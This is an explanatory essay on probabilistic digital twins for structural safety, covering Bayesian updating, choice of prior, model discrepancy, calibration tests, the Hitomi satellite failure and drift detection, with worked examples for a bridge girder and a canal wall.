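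The Air Force Research Laboratory began investing in its Airframe Digital Twin programme around 2009. *The Digital Twin Concept* (Kobryn, 2020) explains that the programme aims to reduce or eliminate safety factors that apply to a whole fleet throughout its life, and to use probabilities calculated for each aircraft instead. The twin would account for how each aircraft was built, repaired and flown, since crews at a training base fly differently from crews at a forward base. It would update when new flight or maintenance records arrived.

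The existing method already performs well. Babish puts losses from structural failure at about three aircraft per ten million flight hours, a tenth of the rate for all noncombat causes. The Air Force also already adjusts each aircraft's inspection intervals to its recorded use. A twin would therefore mainly add an explicit probability and a way to learn from what inspectors find.

Fatigue cracks take thousands of flight hours to grow, so the laboratory chose to test the idea on the ground. *Airframe Digital Twin Spiral 1* (Wang, Asher and colleagues, 2017) describes the preparations. Thirteen actuators would bend and twist real fighter wings through a sequence of 1,001 simulated flights. The team scaled the loads to cause enough damage for a demonstration and shortened the sequence to fit within a year. The twin would follow ten locations, five of which had cracked in an earlier durability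 test, and calculate the chance of failure at each. Inspectors would check the two wings at regular intervals and feed their findings into the twin. The laboratory also planned to withhold some of the flight data, because records from real flights go missing.

Kobryn reported that the experiment was running at 200 simulated flights a week. The Air Force does not appear to have published the results, so there is no public evidence from the programme's main test that updating improved the forecasts. Even good results would have supported only the predictions of crack growth, not the failure probabilities, because a thousand flights are too few to confirm a loss rate of three in ten million hours.

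An earlier programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency, did report a gain from combining sensor readings with a crack-growth model for the outer wing panel of the EA-6B, a Navy jet. According to slides by Christodoulou (2013), the prediction's uncertainty fell about threefold, and the panel's expected life rose from about 47,000 load cycles to 87,000 "with no increase in risk".

Narrower uncertainty alone can produce a gain of this size. Suppose the panel's mean predicted life is 100,000 cycles with a standard deviation of 17,500, and the operator retires it three standard deviations before the mean, at 47,500 cycles. If the standard deviation falls to a third of its value and the mean stays the same, the same rule allows 82,500 cycles. The operator then flies the panel for longer at the same calculated risk. Whether a twin makes an aircraft safer depends partly on whether the operator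 uses the narrower uncertainty to reduce risk or to keep parts in service longer.

The probabilities also cover only the places that engineers thought to include, so a twin that tracks ten points on a wing gives no probability for an eleventh. Aerospace Testing International's *SwRI details how updated aircraft fatigue analysis reduced risk* (2025) describes a large, unexpected crack near the cockpit of a T-38 trainer. After the crack was found, risk analysis helped to set a more effective inspection schedule. Babish does not expect structural analysis to replace most full-scale tests in the medium term.

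### A canal wall that survived low water

Civil engineers have worked out the method in more detail. *Bayesian Data Integration and Model Updating in Probabilistic Digital Twins* (Cotoarbă, Mavritsakis and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for structures built in or against the ground, which treats data differently depending on how they relate to the twin's parameters.

Property data measure a parameter more or less directly, like the thickness of steel lost to corrosion or the stiffness of a soil. Each measurement concerns only one or a few parameters, so the twin can apply Bayes' rule by ordinary numerical integration. Behaviour data, such as how far a wall has moved, depend on many parameters at once. To learn from them, the twin must run its model of the structure for many combinations of parameters and see which fit the observed movement.

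The framework's first example shows why it helps to measure both sag and corrosion. A steel beam 10 metres long corrodes for 20 years, and engineers measure its sag every year and its corrosion every five years. If the beam sags more than expected, its steel may be more flexible or it may have lost more metal. The early sag readings cannot distinguish between these explanations. Once the first corrosion measurement narrows the estimate of metal loss, the sag readings become much more informative about the steel's flexibility.

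Running the full model thousands of times is slow, so the twin also builds a fast approximation. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that interpolates between completed runs and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The twin then chooses where to run the full model next. It picks the point where the approximation is least able to tell whether a combination of parameters fits the data, which it measures by comparing the distance from the dividing line, *μ*, with the approximation's own uncertainty, *σ*:

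$$U = \frac{|\mu|}{\sigma}$$

A small *U* means that the point could fall on either side. As the beam corrodes and the posterior moves, the twin adds runs in the newly relevant region and keeps the old ones. With an average of 52 runs, it reached almost the same posterior as a version that used the full model throughout, which needed 57,942 runs.

Both versions reprocessed all the sag readings to date at each update. Cotoarbă and colleagues also tried the more usual procedure, in which each posterior becomes the next prior. The estimates hardly changed, but the stated standard deviation for the steel's elasticity was about a third too small. They warn that samples only approximate each posterior, and that the errors can accumulate across updates.

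An error of that size matters far more for a failure probability than for an estimate. If the girder twin estimated the damage correctly but understated its standard deviation by a third, at 1.6 points instead of 2.4, it would calculate the probability of exceeding the 20% limit as about 0.006% instead of 0.51%, which is more than 80 times too low.

The second example is a steel wall that holds back the soil beside a canal, inspired by a stretch of the Amsterdam–Rhine Canal at Utrecht. Soil and groundwater push the wall towards the canal, and the water in the canal pushes back. The wall fails if the bending stress exceeds the strength of the steel:

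$$\frac{M}{W} > f_y$$

Here *M* is the bending moment, *W* measures how well the wall's cross-section resists bending, and $f_y$ is the stress at which the steel yields. Corrosion reduces *W*. At the prior's average corrosion rate, the wall loses about 3 of its 8.5 millimetres of thickness in 20 years.

The twin receives one soil investigation, a corrosion measurement every five years, and the water levels each year. It also uses the fact that the wall is still standing. In year 13 the canal's operator lowers the water for maintenance to about 1.6 metres below its usual level, which removes much of the wall's support, but the wall holds. The twin can now discard every combination of parameters with which the wall would have failed and rescale the probabilities of the rest. This raises its estimate of the steel's strength and lowers the probability of failure.

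A simple case shows the size of the effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a wall is weak, and that a weak wall would survive such an event three times in ten while a sound wall always would. After the wall survives, the chance that it is weak is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 3.2\%$$

A digital twin can update on a wall's survival through an unusually severe year, which design calculations cannot do. This is one of the better arguments for using the twin's own probabilities as safety evidence. Survival through an ordinary year is much less informative, because weak walls survive ordinary years too.

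The canal results only demonstrate the method, using measurements that Cotoarbă and colleagues generated from an assumed true state. They deliberately started the twin with soil that was too strong, steel that was too weak and corrosion that was too slow, and updating corrected these errors. For simplicity, they assumed that the bending model has no error of its own. They also left out corrosion of the anchor that holds the wall in place, so the calculated probability covers only yielding of the steel wall.

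### From a probability to a decision

An operator needs a limit to act on these probabilities. Under US Air Force guidance, a chance of catastrophic structural failure above one in 100,000 per flight is unacceptable, and engineers should consider inspection, repair, operating restrictions or replacement when the chance is in a range below that limit.

Suppose the bridge owner will accept at most a 5% chance that the girder's loss exceeds 20%. That chance is 0.51% today. Without further readings, it rises to 2.4% after one month and 6.8% after two, because the damage grows and the twin becomes less certain of it. The owner therefore has to take another reading or restrict traffic before the end of the second month. If lighter trains are safe up to a loss of 25%, limiting the bridge to those trains keeps the chance of exceeding the safe loss under 5% for five months. The owner can use the same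 distribution to set an inspection date and to judge how much a load limit would help. Kobryn stresses that operators want such requirements early enough to plan for them.

The twin is also uncertain about its parameters, and an operator who plans with the most likely values may take too much risk. *Adaptive planning for risk-aware predictive digital twins*, by Tezzele, Carr and colleagues, studies an unmanned aircraft that delivers packages. At each step the aircraft can make a gentle manoeuvre or a faster, aggressive one that is more likely to damage the wing. The twin does not know the chance of damage, *q*, for either manoeuvre, so it keeps a probability distribution over *q* for each and updates it by counting how often damage follows.

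Their planner does not use the most likely value of *q*. It uses the conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, which here is the average over the worst quarter of the distribution:

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.75}(q) = E\left[\,q \mid q \ge q_{0.75}\,\right]$$

There is a 75% chance that *q* is below the threshold $q_{0.75}$. With the priors in the study, the most likely chance of damage is 1.5% for a gentle manoeuvre and 5% for an aggressive one. The averages over the worst quarter, where *q* is above the threshold, are about 5.8% and 17.5%.

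Using the worst-quarter averages instead of the most likely values can reverse the decision. In the study, a gentle step costs 25 units and an aggressive one 10, so flying aggressively saves 15 per step. Suppose each new level of wing damage eventually costs 300. With the most likely values, the extra damage from an aggressive step costs about 10 on average, so the aircraft should fly aggressively. With the worst-quarter averages, it costs about 35, so the aircraft should fly gently until it has better information.

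In a simulated mission of 40 steps, the aircraft switched from gentle to aggressive manoeuvres as the twin revised its estimates. The mission's cost was 22% below the twin's initial forecast, largely because the planner began with deliberately pessimistic damage rates, while the true rates were 3% and 10%. A second mission, planned with most likely values, also cost 22% less than initially forecast, but it had different priors and a lower true damage rate for gentle manoeuvres. The two results therefore cannot show how much performance the cautious measure sacrifices or how much protection it gives.

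Tezzele and colleagues also point out that no plan can guarantee safe arrival unless gentle manoeuvres never cause damage or the trip is too short for damage to reach the limit. In other cases they assign a very high penalty to a crash and minimise the expected total. An operator and a regulator may choose different values for that penalty.

### Who chooses the prior

A posterior probability of failure is good evidence only if the model is adequate, the noise figures are accurate and the prior is defensible. Kobryn lists the validation of probabilistic simulations among the remaining challenges. Later measurements can at least expose a poor model or a wrong noise figure. The prior raises a different problem, because it represents what someone believed before the measurements, and the parties to an approval have different reasons for their beliefs.

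Consider three priors for the girder, each followed by the same reading of 16%:

| Who might choose it | Prior mean and standard deviation | Posterior mean and standard deviation | Probability that the loss exceeds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confident developer | 8%, 3 points | 12.0%, 2.1 points | 0.008% |
| The owner in the earlier example | 10%, 4 points | 13.8%, 2.4 points | 0.51% |
| A cautious regulator | 12%, 5 points | 14.9%, 2.6 points | 2.5% |

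None of the three priors is absurd, and their posterior estimates of damage are within three points of each other, but the probabilities differ by a factor of about 300.

Developers can argue that they should choose the prior because they know most about the asset, but they also benefit from a low estimated probability of failure. A regulator has no such incentive, but may know little about the particular girder, and an overly pessimistic prior leads to the closure of sound bridges. Even people with no stake in the result can choose very different priors. In the two drone missions, the same researchers used priors whose most likely damage rates for an aggressive manoeuvre were 5% and 20%, when the true rate was 10% in both. The simulations of the Hörnefors bridge showed that a bad enough prior can lead to collapse.

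One compromise is to take the prior from the fleet. The twin then starts from the design calculation that supporters of this view want to replace, and updates it with data from the individual asset. This works well for an aircraft type with decades of records and poorly for a new design or a one-off bridge. The records also need to contain enough detail. Babish complains that a certificate showing only that a batch of metal met the minimum specification contains "no useful engineering data", and wants programmes to keep the actual test results for risk calculations decades later.

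Supporters reply that enough data will make the choice unimportant. Suppose the sensor took ten readings that averaged 16% while the girder's damage stayed constant. The developer's estimate would then be 15.3% and the regulator's 15.9%. The probabilities they assign to the damage exceeding the limit would still differ about fiftyfold, but both would be below one in 200,000, and no bridge owner would act on the difference. The reply is less convincing for an aircraft, where the acceptable probabilities are far smaller and inspectors may check a given location only a few times in the aircraft's life.

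A workable rule would be to fix and justify the prior before the data arrive, so that nobody can choose one to make a worrying reading look acceptable. The developer would then report the probability under its own prior and under a cautious one set by the regulator. If both lead to the same decision, the developer and regulator don't need to agree on a prior. With a limit of 1%, the two priors lead to different decisions for the single reading in the table, so the owner should take more readings before letting heavy trains cross.

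## Whether the twin's stated confidence can be trusted

Enough readings make the choice of prior unimportant, but they do not correct an error in the model. Bayes' rule narrows the posterior as data accumulate, whether or not the model is right, so a twin can report a wrong value with near certainty.

Suppose the girder has really lost 22% of its stiffness, which is over the 20% limit, and every reading is 5 points too low on average. The sensor may have an offset. Or the sensor may work perfectly, but the twin infers stiffness from how far the girder sags and assumes that the bearings turn freely. If rust has seized the bearings, they hold the girder straighter and hide some of the damage. Either way, the readings scatter around 17%, with the usual standard deviation of 3 points. Starting from the owner's prior (10%, with a standard deviation of 4 points), the twin reports:

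| Readings | Estimated loss | Standard deviation | Stated probability that the loss exceeds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 2.4 points | 1.1% |
| 10 | 16.6% | 0.92 points | 0.013% |
| 100 | 17.0% | 0.30 points | about 10⁻²⁴ |

The last row comes from the same rule as before, with a hundred readings in place of one:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{10/4^2 + 100 \times 17/3^2}{1/4^2 + 100/3^2} \approx 17.0, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/4^2 + 100/3^2}} \approx 0.30$$

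More data brings the estimate closer to the truth, but the stated uncertainty shrinks faster than the error, so the stated confidence becomes much less reliable. The true loss is 3 standard deviations above the estimate after one reading and 17 after a hundred. The confident developer and the cautious regulator from the previous section would also both arrive at about 17%, so their agreement would not show that the estimate is right.

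The calculation treats the damage as constant. If the twin instead allows for a random change of 1 point a month, its standard deviation levels off at 1.6 points. It then reports a chance of about 3%, which is less extreme but still far too low.

In general, the posterior settles on the parameter value whose predicted readings come closest to the real ones. Writing $p_{\text{true}}(y)$ for the real distribution of readings, that value is:

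$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \int p_{\text{true}}(y)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{true}}(y)}{p(y \mid \theta)}\,dy$$

The integral, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match. For the girder, it is zero at a loss of 17%, so that wrong value fits the readings perfectly.

False certainty also makes the twin hard to correct. Suppose the twin estimates a loss of 17.0% after a hundred sensor readings, and an independent measurement accurate to 1 point then shows 22%. Bayes' rule moves the estimate only to 17.4%. *Efficient treatment of model discrepancy by Gaussian Processes* (2018) found a similar effect in a model fitted to two kinds of data. When the analysis ignored the model's errors, the fit followed the plentiful biased observations and missed the sparse good ones.

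### Model discrepancy and the simple machine

The standard treatment of this problem dates from 2001, when Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, added a term for what the model gets wrong. (By calibration they mean parameter fitting.) An observation *z* made under conditions *x* becomes:

$$z = f(x, \theta) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here *f* is the model's prediction with parameters *θ*, *ε* is sensor noise, and *δ* is the model discrepancy, which remains even with the best parameters. Nobody knows the shape of *δ* beforehand, so Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a Gaussian process prior, which allows any reasonably smooth curve.

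Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed in 2014 how much depends on this term, using an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. The model says that work is proportional to effort, *y* = *βx*, and the true efficiency *β* is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction:

$$y = \frac{0.65\,x}{1 + 0.05\,x}$$

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2014) estimates efficiency with a model that ignores friction. With 11 observations at efforts between 0.1 and 4, the estimate is 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029, which puts it 3 standard deviations from the true value. With 91 observations, it is 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012, which puts it more than 6 standard deviations away. Unlimited data from this range would give exactly 0.565. The estimate also depends on where the data come from, since unlimited data at efforts between 2 and 6 would give 0.529.

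His second example is closer to a safety problem. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools, and the aim is to predict its peak temperature. The model has roughly the right shape but the wrong law of cooling. Fitted to the early part of the heating, it predicts a peak of 19.4, when the true peak is 12.2. Fitted to data that include the peak, it gives 11.85 with a standard deviation of 0.08. This estimate is four standard deviations too low, even though the fit looks good, and an engineer who used it to set a temperature limit would leave too little margin.

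Adding a discrepancy term with a vague prior only partly helps. For the simple machine, the posterior for *β* becomes much wider and no longer gets worse with more data, but it still misses the true value. Predictions become accurate within the range of the observations, but more observations do not improve predictions outside it, because the data contain no information about the discrepancy there. This qualifies the advice in *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026), a review that recommends a discrepancy term to help prevent biased parameter estimates.

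The same happens with the girder if the twin allows for an unknown constant offset in the readings, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. After a hundred readings, it estimates the loss at 14.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points and a 1.1% chance of exceeding the limit. It reported the same figures after a single reading when it assumed no offset. Further readings hardly change them, since all the readings share the same offset, and the true loss is still 3 standard deviations from the estimate.

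To do better, the twin needs real knowledge about the discrepancy. For the simple machine, Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan specified that the discrepancy is zero at zero effort and becomes more negative as effort rises, as it would with friction. O'Hagan concludes that better prior knowledge gives a better chance of recovering the physical parameter. Engineers often know the direction of an error, for example that seized bearings can only make a girder look stiffer than it is. They are less likely to know the error's size, and forecasting outside the observed range also requires knowing how the error behaves there.

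### When two explanations fit equally well

The vague prior fails because the enlarged model is non-identifiable: different parameter values can explain exactly the same data. Whatever value of *θ* someone proposes, some discrepancy makes the model match reality *r*(*x*) perfectly:

$$\delta(x) = r(x) - f(x, \theta)$$

The data would be the same if the girder had a 17% loss and the readings were accurate, or if it had a 22% loss and the readings were 5 points low. A 17% loss is 3 points below the limit, but a 22% loss exceeds it.

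Non-identifiability can arise even without discrepancy. In the corroding beam that Cotoarbă and colleagues studied, extra sag could mean either that the steel was more flexible or that corrosion had removed metal. The beam would fail at a different load in each case, because losing 15% of the cross-section's resistance to bending raises the stress under the same load by about 18%, while more flexible steel leaves it unchanged. A twin could therefore fit the sag perfectly and still be wrong about its cause.

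Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, propose a way to make the parameters identifiable. They split the total mismatch into a part caused by wrong parameter values and a part that would remain with the right ones, and they fix the average of the second part in advance, suggesting zero if nothing is known about it. This works mathematically, but the estimate then depends on the assumed average. For the girder, an average of zero gives a loss of 17%, and an average of −5 gives 22%. Li and Xiong acknowledge that different constraints amount to different definitions of the parameter, which may not match its true value.

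Some researchers define a parameter's right value as the one that makes the model fit best. That is sensible for a tuning parameter with no physical meaning, but a girder's remaining strength doesn't depend on which value makes the model fit best.

### Remedies and what they cost

Developers have several ways to stop a twin from becoming overconfident, and most of them widen its uncertainty without correcting its estimate.

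One is to inflate the sensor's noise variance. Another is to temper the likelihood, which means raising it to a power *η* below 1 so that each reading counts for less:

$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(y \mid x)^{\eta}\,p(x)$$

For the girder these are the same calculation. With *η* = 0.1, or ten times the noise variance, a hundred readings count as ten, and the stated probability of exceeding the limit rises from 10⁻²⁴ to 0.013%, while the estimate stays near 17%. The twin also becomes slower to detect real damage. The gain of the monthly filter falls from 0.28 to 0.10, so five readings after a sudden jump the estimate reflects only 41% of it, short of the 75% required in the earlier example.

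Tempering is easier to justify when successive errors resemble each other. Andrés Arcones, Weiser and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding model-form uncertainty in probabilistic calibration of digital twins for bridges*, measured this resemblance on the Nibelungenbrücke, a bridge over the Rhine at Worms, Germany. Their model predicts temperatures inside the concrete from the air temperature, wind and sunshine. They fitted it to 1,409 half-hourly readings from each of four sensors. The model's errors changed so slowly that each sensor's readings carried only as much information as 9 to 77 independent ones. Treating the readings as independent would make the standard errors of the fitted parameters 4 to 12 times too small.

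The same study put the discrepancy inside the model instead of adding it to the output. The model leaves out the asphalt on the deck, shade, and sunlight on the sides of the bridge. To account for these omissions, the team let two factors that control heat exchange at the surface vary at random and fitted the amount of variation to the data. This lets the uncertainty carry through the physics to quantities that no sensor measures. At the sensor near the top of the deck, the error left to be treated as noise fell from 1.25 °C with no corrections to 0.28 °C.

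However, the fitted factors are no longer believable as physical quantities. One should be about 1 if the model is right, but its fitted distribution has a median of 1.7 and a mean of 21. Andrés Arcones and colleagues say this factor carries model error and does not describe real convection. The fit also pushed another parameter, the rate at which heat spreads through the concrete, to the edge of its permitted range, and they advise against using that value elsewhere. An assessor could use such signs as a warning. Andrés Arcones and colleagues also caution that the resulting uncertainty covers only errors that their chosen factors can reproduce, and does not bound all modelling errors.

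Sharing information between twins of similar assets can reduce their uncertainty. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) tested this on simulated assets with different true parameters. Twins without a discrepancy term gave biased and overconfident estimates. Sharing information about parameters and discrepancies narrowed the uncertainty by 54% in one version and 70% in another, and the intervals still covered the true values. But comparing the twins in a fleet of girders will not reveal an error common to all of them, for example if every twin assumes free bearings and every bearing has seized.

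A more cautious method, Bayesian history matching, discards parameter values that cannot plausibly explain the data, without ranking the rest. In *Learning model discrepancy*, Gardner, Rogers and colleagues (2020) combine it with a Gaussian process. For the girder, history matching with a 3-point allowance for discrepancy and a cut-off at three standard deviations would keep every loss between about 8% and 26%. The owner would at least see that the readings do not rule out a loss above the limit, but would get no probability to act on.

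Competing models usually give the most useful answer when engineers can name the likely errors. Suppose they assign an 80% prior probability to the readings being accurate and 20% to their being 5 points low. Because the prior for the damage centres on 10%, readings that average 17% favour the first explanation by about 19 to 1, and the probability of the second falls to 1.3%. If the second is true, the damage is almost certainly over the limit, so the twin reports a 1.3% chance of exceeding it. That figure is the same after a hundred readings or ten thousand.

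With both models in the twin, the independent measurement of 22% raises the probability of the second explanation to more than 99.9%, whereas the twin with one model moved its estimate by less than half a percentage point. But the 20% was a judgement, and the method only protects against errors that someone has listed.

### Tests of calibration

Engineers can measure a twin's statistical calibration, which is how well its stated probabilities agree with what happens. The simplest test is interval coverage. If the twin gives a 90% interval for each future reading, about 90% of the readings should fall inside their intervals.

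The probability integral transform uses the whole distribution. For each reading $y_t$, engineers find the share of the twin's predicted distribution $F_t$ that lies below it:

$$u_t = F_t(y_t)$$

If the predicted distributions are right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many near both ends mean the distributions are too narrow, too many in the middle mean they are too wide, and too many toward one end mean they are biased.

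Proper scoring rules give each forecast a penalty, and a forecaster gets the lowest average penalty by reporting the true probability. With the Brier score, the penalty is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. For an event with a true chance of 30%, a forecast of 30% has an average penalty of 0.21 and a forecast of 10% has one of 0.25. The logarithmic score is a proper score for a full distribution, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability density at the observed value. Unlike coverage, these scores also reward precision, so a twin can't do well just by giving very wide intervals.

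All of these tests need a lot of data. Suppose an assessor requires at least 42 of 50 readings to fall inside the twin's 90% intervals. A twin whose intervals do cover 90% of readings passes 94% of the time, but one whose intervals cover only 80% still passes about 31% of the time. Collecting 50 monthly readings takes more than four years. If the errors are correlated, as at Worms, the evidence is even weaker.

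A more basic limitation is that the tests compare the twin with its readings, which may share its error. Once the overconfident girder twin's estimate has settled at 17%, it predicts readings that average 17% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the sensor's readings match that prediction. The twin passes all three tests even though it assigns odds of 10²⁴ to 1 against something that is true. The accuracy figures for the UK airspace twin are more informative here because radar shows where the aircraft actually went.

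Good calibration in the middle of a distribution is also weak evidence of good calibration in its tails. Suppose two twins both estimate the girder's loss at 10%, with the same 90% interval of about 6% to 14%, so no test of their 90% intervals can tell them apart. One uses a normal distribution and gives a chance of about 1 in 65,000 that the loss exceeds 20%. The other uses a heavier-tailed distribution (Student's *t* with four degrees of freedom) and gives a chance of about 1 in 350.

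Scoring rules have almost no data to use for failures that nobody has observed. Suppose one twin estimates the chance of structural failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight and another estimates it at 1 in 1,000. After 100 flights without a failure, the evidence favours the first twin by only 1.1 to 1, and it takes about 3,000 such flights to reach 20 to 1. Until a failure occurs, the twin that predicts the lower chance of failure always scores better.

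### A satellite that rejected the right measurement

In March 2016 the Japanese space agency JAXA lost its X-ray observatory Hitomi after an onboard estimator settled on a wrong value and then rejected the data that would have corrected it. The estimator was a Kalman filter in the attitude control system, which keeps a satellite pointing the right way. Hitomi was not a digital twin, but twins use the same kind of filter to update their estimates. According to Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?*, the satellite cost $273 million.

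JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the failure from partial telemetry and simulations. The satellite measured its rotation with gyroscopes, which drift slightly, and its orientation with an accurate star tracker. A filter combined the two sets of measurements and estimated the gyroscopes' error. After each manoeuvre, the software reset the filter with a high gain so observations could resume quickly. This made the estimated error jump briefly, until star tracker data brought it back down.

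On 26 March the star tracker started tracking after a manoeuvre but dropped out within minutes. The estimated gyroscope error froze at 21.7 degrees an hour. The satellite was not turning, but the software now calculated that it was and used the reaction wheels to stop the supposed rotation, which set the satellite spinning slowly.

When the star tracker recovered, its direction differed from the software's estimate by more than 1 degree. At 21.7 degrees an hour, an error of that size builds up in under three minutes. The software was set to ignore the star tracker when the difference was that large, because the tracker sometimes gave noisy data and the gyroscopes were normally accurate. It therefore rejected the correct measurement for hours.

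The satellite also had a sun sensor that could have exposed the error, but the designers had decided not to use it for this check because its reliable field of view was narrower than the satellite's normal pointing range. The software instead inferred the sun's direction from its own attitude estimate, so the check relied on the same faulty estimate it was meant to test.

The wrong estimate was only one cause of Hitomi's destruction. As the satellite turned, its wheels approached their limit, and the software switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. About a month earlier, an operator at a support company had entered negative numbers where the thruster settings needed positive ones, and nobody had checked them in the simulator. The thrusters therefore sped up the spin until the solar panels broke off.

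Hitomi is only a partial analogy for an overconfident twin, because its software used a fixed threshold of 1 degree and did not calculate its own uncertainty. But many filters reject readings that lie too many standard deviations from the prediction, so false confidence can also make them reject correct readings. The independent measurement of 22% lies 4.8 standard deviations from the girder twin's prediction, so a filter with the common cut-off of three would discard it.

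JAXA also found that the project had detailed requirements for good observations but few for safety. During development, reviewers noticed that the estimated error rose after a reset. They decided that the filter needed no adjustment, but not everyone on the committee understood that this was the conclusion. The project considered an automatic alarm for a star tracker that stopped contributing data, but left watching for this to ground staff, whose instructions were not clear enough. Hitomi's loss fits well with the argument in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) that a twin's performance depends more on how sensing, estimation and decisions interact than on how well its model does alone.

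### Claims that could turn out false

De Domenico, d'Andrea and colleagues (2026) think the term "digital twin" is losing its scientific meaning. In *A digital twin should make a risky claim* (*Nature Physics*), they would reserve it for a model that can be updated, "tested against intervention and shown to fail".

The overconfident girder twin does well by this standard because its claim is easy to refute. Its 95% interval for the loss is 16.4% to 17.5%, and one independent measurement of 22% refutes it. Its statement that the girder is safe today can also be tested by taking such a measurement. A claim that a wing has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on each flight is much harder to refute. Thousands of safe flights are compatible with that claim but also with a risk ten times higher, and a single failure could be bad luck.

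Developers can respond by using the same model to make predictions that are more exposed to being proved wrong, but whose failure would not hurt anyone. The girder twin could predict how far the girder will sag under a train of known weight that stops at an unusual position, and a wing twin could predict the length of a crack before inspectors take the wing apart. However, success under ordinary loads does not show that the model is right near failure, which is the weakness O'Hagan found with extrapolation. Engineers can load a retired girder until it breaks, but that tests the method on a different girder from the one in service.

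The check must also be independent of the twin's assumptions. If engineers interpret a load test with the same model, which assumes the bearings are free, they will find 17% again. They would have to free the bearings first or measure the steel's thickness directly.

Testing a twin against interventions is also difficult because operators act on its output. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) treats assessing a twin with real-world data as a causal inference problem. If an owner closes every bridge that the twin rates as weak, and none of them collapses, we can't tell from the record whether any would have collapsed under traffic. There are also few cases to learn from. Chen and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than 10% of digital twin studies demonstrated any feedback from the twin to the asset.

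De Domenico and colleagues are right about what makes a twin scientific, but a safety assessor cannot demand a direct test of every claim that matters. For rare failures, the assessor can realistically demand claims that an independent measurement could contradict about the conditions shortly before failure, and a reason to think the model still holds from those conditions to failure itself.

### Consequences for the four approaches

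Approving only fixed versions gives limited protection against false certainty, because a fixed version may still update its state estimate, and the girder twin became falsely certain through those updates alone. One benefit of freezing the model is that, if a load test reveals the size of the discrepancy, the result stays relevant until the model or the asset's behaviour changes.

A plan approved in advance can limit the twin's stated confidence. The authority might set a minimum standard deviation of 2 points for the girder unless an independent measurement supports a smaller one. After a hundred readings, the twin would report a 6.7% chance of exceeding the limit instead of 10⁻²⁴, and the owner who accepts at most 5% would have to act. The minimum is a judgement about discrepancy, so the developer has to justify it when submitting the plan.

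Continuous assurance needs indicators that do not depend on the twin's usual sensor. The earlier indicator, which counted large gaps between readings and predictions, would show nothing wrong with this girder. An annual independent measurement would expose the error if engineers compared it with the twin's prediction before the twin updated on it. Another indicator is the number of consecutive measurements the software has rejected, which would have risen steadily on Hitomi.

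The difficulty is greatest for those who would use the twin's own probabilities as safety evidence, because a very small probability is only as good as the model behind it. If *w* is the chance that the model is badly wrong, $p$ the twin's stated probability of failure, and $q$ the probability of failure when the model is wrong, then:

$$P(\text{failure}) = (1 - w)\,p + w\,q$$

If there is a 1% chance (*w*) that the model is badly wrong, and a 10% chance (*q*) of exceeding the limit in that case, the total risk of exceeding the limit is at least 0.1%, however small the twin's own estimate (*p*) becomes. More readings from the same sensor cannot lower that minimum. Supporters can still use the twin to decide which girders to inspect first, because a bias that affects all the girders equally doesn't change their order. To claim a risk of 1 in 100,000, they would need evidence about *w* and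 *q* from outside the twin.

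## Whether drift can be detected and traced to its cause

The sensor bias in the previous section was there from the first reading. Drift develops later, as a twin and an asset that once agreed move apart, so engineers at least have something to look for: readings that used to match the predictions stop matching them. But the mismatch alone doesn't show what has gone wrong, and the right response depends on the cause. Suppose the girder twin predicts readings of about 15% and the sensor starts to give about 20%. There are four broad possibilities:

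| Cause | How it could happen to the girder | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The asset has changed | A weld cracks and the girder loses 5 points of stiffness | Let the twin follow the readings |
| A sensor has changed | The sensor's mounting slips and every reading is 5 points too high | Keep the old estimate and repair the sensor |
| Conditions have left the operating envelope | Extreme heat softens the asphalt, which normally helps to stiffen the deck | Stop relying on the twin and use a fallback |
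| Earlier updates have corrupted the model | The twin spent a year following a sensor that read too low, and the replacement sensor reads correctly | Go back to a version from before the fault and reprocess the readings |

The twin should adapt only to changes in the asset. If it follows a faulty sensor whose readings drift upward, the owner may close a sound bridge, and if the readings drift downward, heavy trains may cross a weak bridge.

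### Memory and responsiveness

How quickly a twin follows a change depends on how much change its model allows. Take a girder twin that treats the loss as constant and has already processed 100 readings. If the girder suddenly loses another 5 points, 50 more readings move the estimate by only

$$\frac{50/9}{1/16 + 150/9} \times 5 \approx 1.7 \text{ points}$$

The estimate is still 3.3 points too low, and the twin states a standard deviation of 0.24.

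The usual remedy is to let the state wander a little between readings, which makes old readings count for less. The table compares four settings, leaving aside the girder's steady ageing:

| Assumed random change per reading (standard deviation) | Gain | Share of a sudden change recovered after 10 readings | Stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, after 100 readings | 0.01 | 9% | 0.3 points |
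| 0.3 points | 0.10 | 63% | 0.9 points |
| 1 point | 0.28 | 96% | 1.6 points |
| 3 points | 0.62 | Nearly 100% | 2.4 points |

With a wander of 1 point, the twin recovers from the crack in less than a year of monthly readings, but its standard deviation never falls below about 1.6 points.

None of these settings protects against a faulty sensor, because the gain multiplies the difference between reading and prediction, whatever its cause. If a fault shifts the sensor's readings by 5 points, the twin that recovered 96% of a real change in ten readings will also move 4.8 points towards the false value in ten readings, and its reported standard deviation will not change.

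Digital twins of slowly ageing structures could be updated less often. *Digital Twins and Civil Engineering Phases* (2024) questions the need for constant updating, because structures change very slowly while ambient vibration produces false anomalies. It suggests checking before each update whether it is due. This approach suits gradual damage, such as corrosion in a girder, better than sudden damage, such as a bird strike on a wing.

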